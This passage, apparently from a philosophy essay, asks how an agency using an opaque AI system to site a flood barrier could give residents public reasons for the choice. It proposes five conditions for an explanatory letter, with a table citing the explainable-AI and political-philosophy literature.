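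A flood agency could similarly let its system propose sites and have officials choose among them by published criteria, so that the officials' reasons decided the matter. But people in a town left off the shortlist would still lack an explanation, and the agency would lose much of the benefit of a system whose main strength was weighing the final options.

The agency could instead let the system choose, publish an independent argument for the choice, and promise to reopen the decision if anyone refutes the argument. The agency would have to say that the argument does not describe how the system chose Town A. But the argument would be the agency's real reason for standing by the choice, and residents could contest it even though nobody could follow the system's reasoning.

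### Taking the agency's word

Most residents can't tell whether a letter is faithful, so they have to take the agency's word for it. Someone who accepts a reason only on another's word may seem to have no reason of her own. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen denies that explainable AI can provide public reasons for an opaque system's outputs. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that it can, pointing out that even research done entirely by people leaves some uncertainty about its conclusions.

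People often trust things they don't understand. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which people have relied on for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. People trust medicines partly because of clinical trials and partly because they think regulators care about patients' safety. But someone who takes paracetamol can also notice whether her headache goes away, and she can stop taking it. A resident needs more than the agency's assurance because she can't refuse the floodwater.

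Expert auditors could change the system's inputs or internal states and see whether the letter's account still held. Residents would then have to trust the auditors, who may depend on the agency for their fees. But a person of normal capacities could have trained as an auditor and checked the tests, so the results are accessible in Badano and Bonotti's sense even if the system's reasoning isn't.

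Rival critics, such as the other town's council, could also look for mistakes if they had access to the record and enough money to hire someone who can use it. More detail on request would help them, but not much if the agency could write it afterwards to fit the letter.

A resident can test the letter's predictions herself. Buijsman notes that, on most philosophical accounts, people who grasp an explanation can predict better. But in several studies he cites, people who saw scores for each factor, or counterfactual explanations, were no better at predicting a system's output for new cases. So many current explanations might fail this test. An unfaithful explanation could still pass if the factor given in it and the real factor led to the same predictions in every test case.

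A resident who relied on all these checks would still rely partly on testimony. But the testimony would come from people with opposing interests, who could gain by exposing each other's mistakes, and she would have tried some predictions of her own.

### Five conditions for the barrier letter

These arguments suggest five conditions for a short letter about the barrier. Most of the conditions have some basis in the literature, but the list as a whole is an inference. The table applies the conditions to the original figures, in which Town A scored 30 and Town B scored 20.

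| Condition | What the letter would need | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the difference-makers and value trade-offs | It says that harm downstream counted against each town, and that a pound of harm counted the same as a pound of building costs. | Strevens's rule covers difference-makers. Binns and Lazar want institutions to disclose the values built into a system. |
| Mark what is left out | It says that it omits the forecasting method, and that the system didn't consider wildlife. | Meske and colleagues want approximate explanations labelled as such. Listing what the system ignored is an inference. |
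| Allow further detail | It tells residents where to find the figures, surveys and test results, all dated before the letter. | Lazar thinks the powerful must explain themselves when called on. The rule about dates is an inference. |
| Predict similar cases | A reader can tell that Town B would have won if the harm downstream of Town A had been more than £10 million greater. | Buijsman and the research on predicting models' answers treat prediction as a test of understanding. Requiring it of public letters is an inference. |
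| Bind later decisions | The agency promises to weigh homes and costs in the same way next time, or to explain publicly why it has changed. | Peters describes how reasons bind people. Extending this to an agency and its system is an inference. |

The government's first account, which mentioned only the damage prevented, fails the first and fourth conditions. The account that merged cost and harm into "drawbacks" meets the fourth but fails the first, because it hides the equal weighting.

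An example from Babic and colleagues supports the fifth condition. During a flu outbreak, an authority treats the sickest patients first, then finds it has turned away far more Black patients than white ones. It switches to treating the poorest patients, and the overall numbers come out even. Babic and colleagues think the authority should at least be open about the switch and its reasons. A flood agency that counted homes at full value this year and at half value next year would owe residents the same openness, even if it could defend each decision on its own.

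If the agency relies on an independent argument, the conditions apply to the agency's decision instead of the system's. The difference-makers are then the facts that would lead the agency to withdraw the barrier, and residents should be able to predict when it would do so. The promise to reopen the decision becomes essential, because without it there might be no fact that would change the decision.

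A letter that met all five conditions would not automatically justify the barrier to everyone, since a resident could understand it fully and still reject the weighting. She might accept the decision for another reason, perhaps because an elected council chose the weighting after a public debate. If she didn't, she would at least know from the letter exactly what to campaign against.

For some systems, no short letter could meet the first condition, because each decision depends on hundreds of interacting factors. The agency could adopt a simpler rule and accept somewhat worse flood protection. Or it could tell residents that it can't explain the choice and refer them to the system's test results, as Da Silva would allow for lower-risk medical uses. That letter would be short and true, but it wouldn't help a resident who thinks the system undervalued her home.
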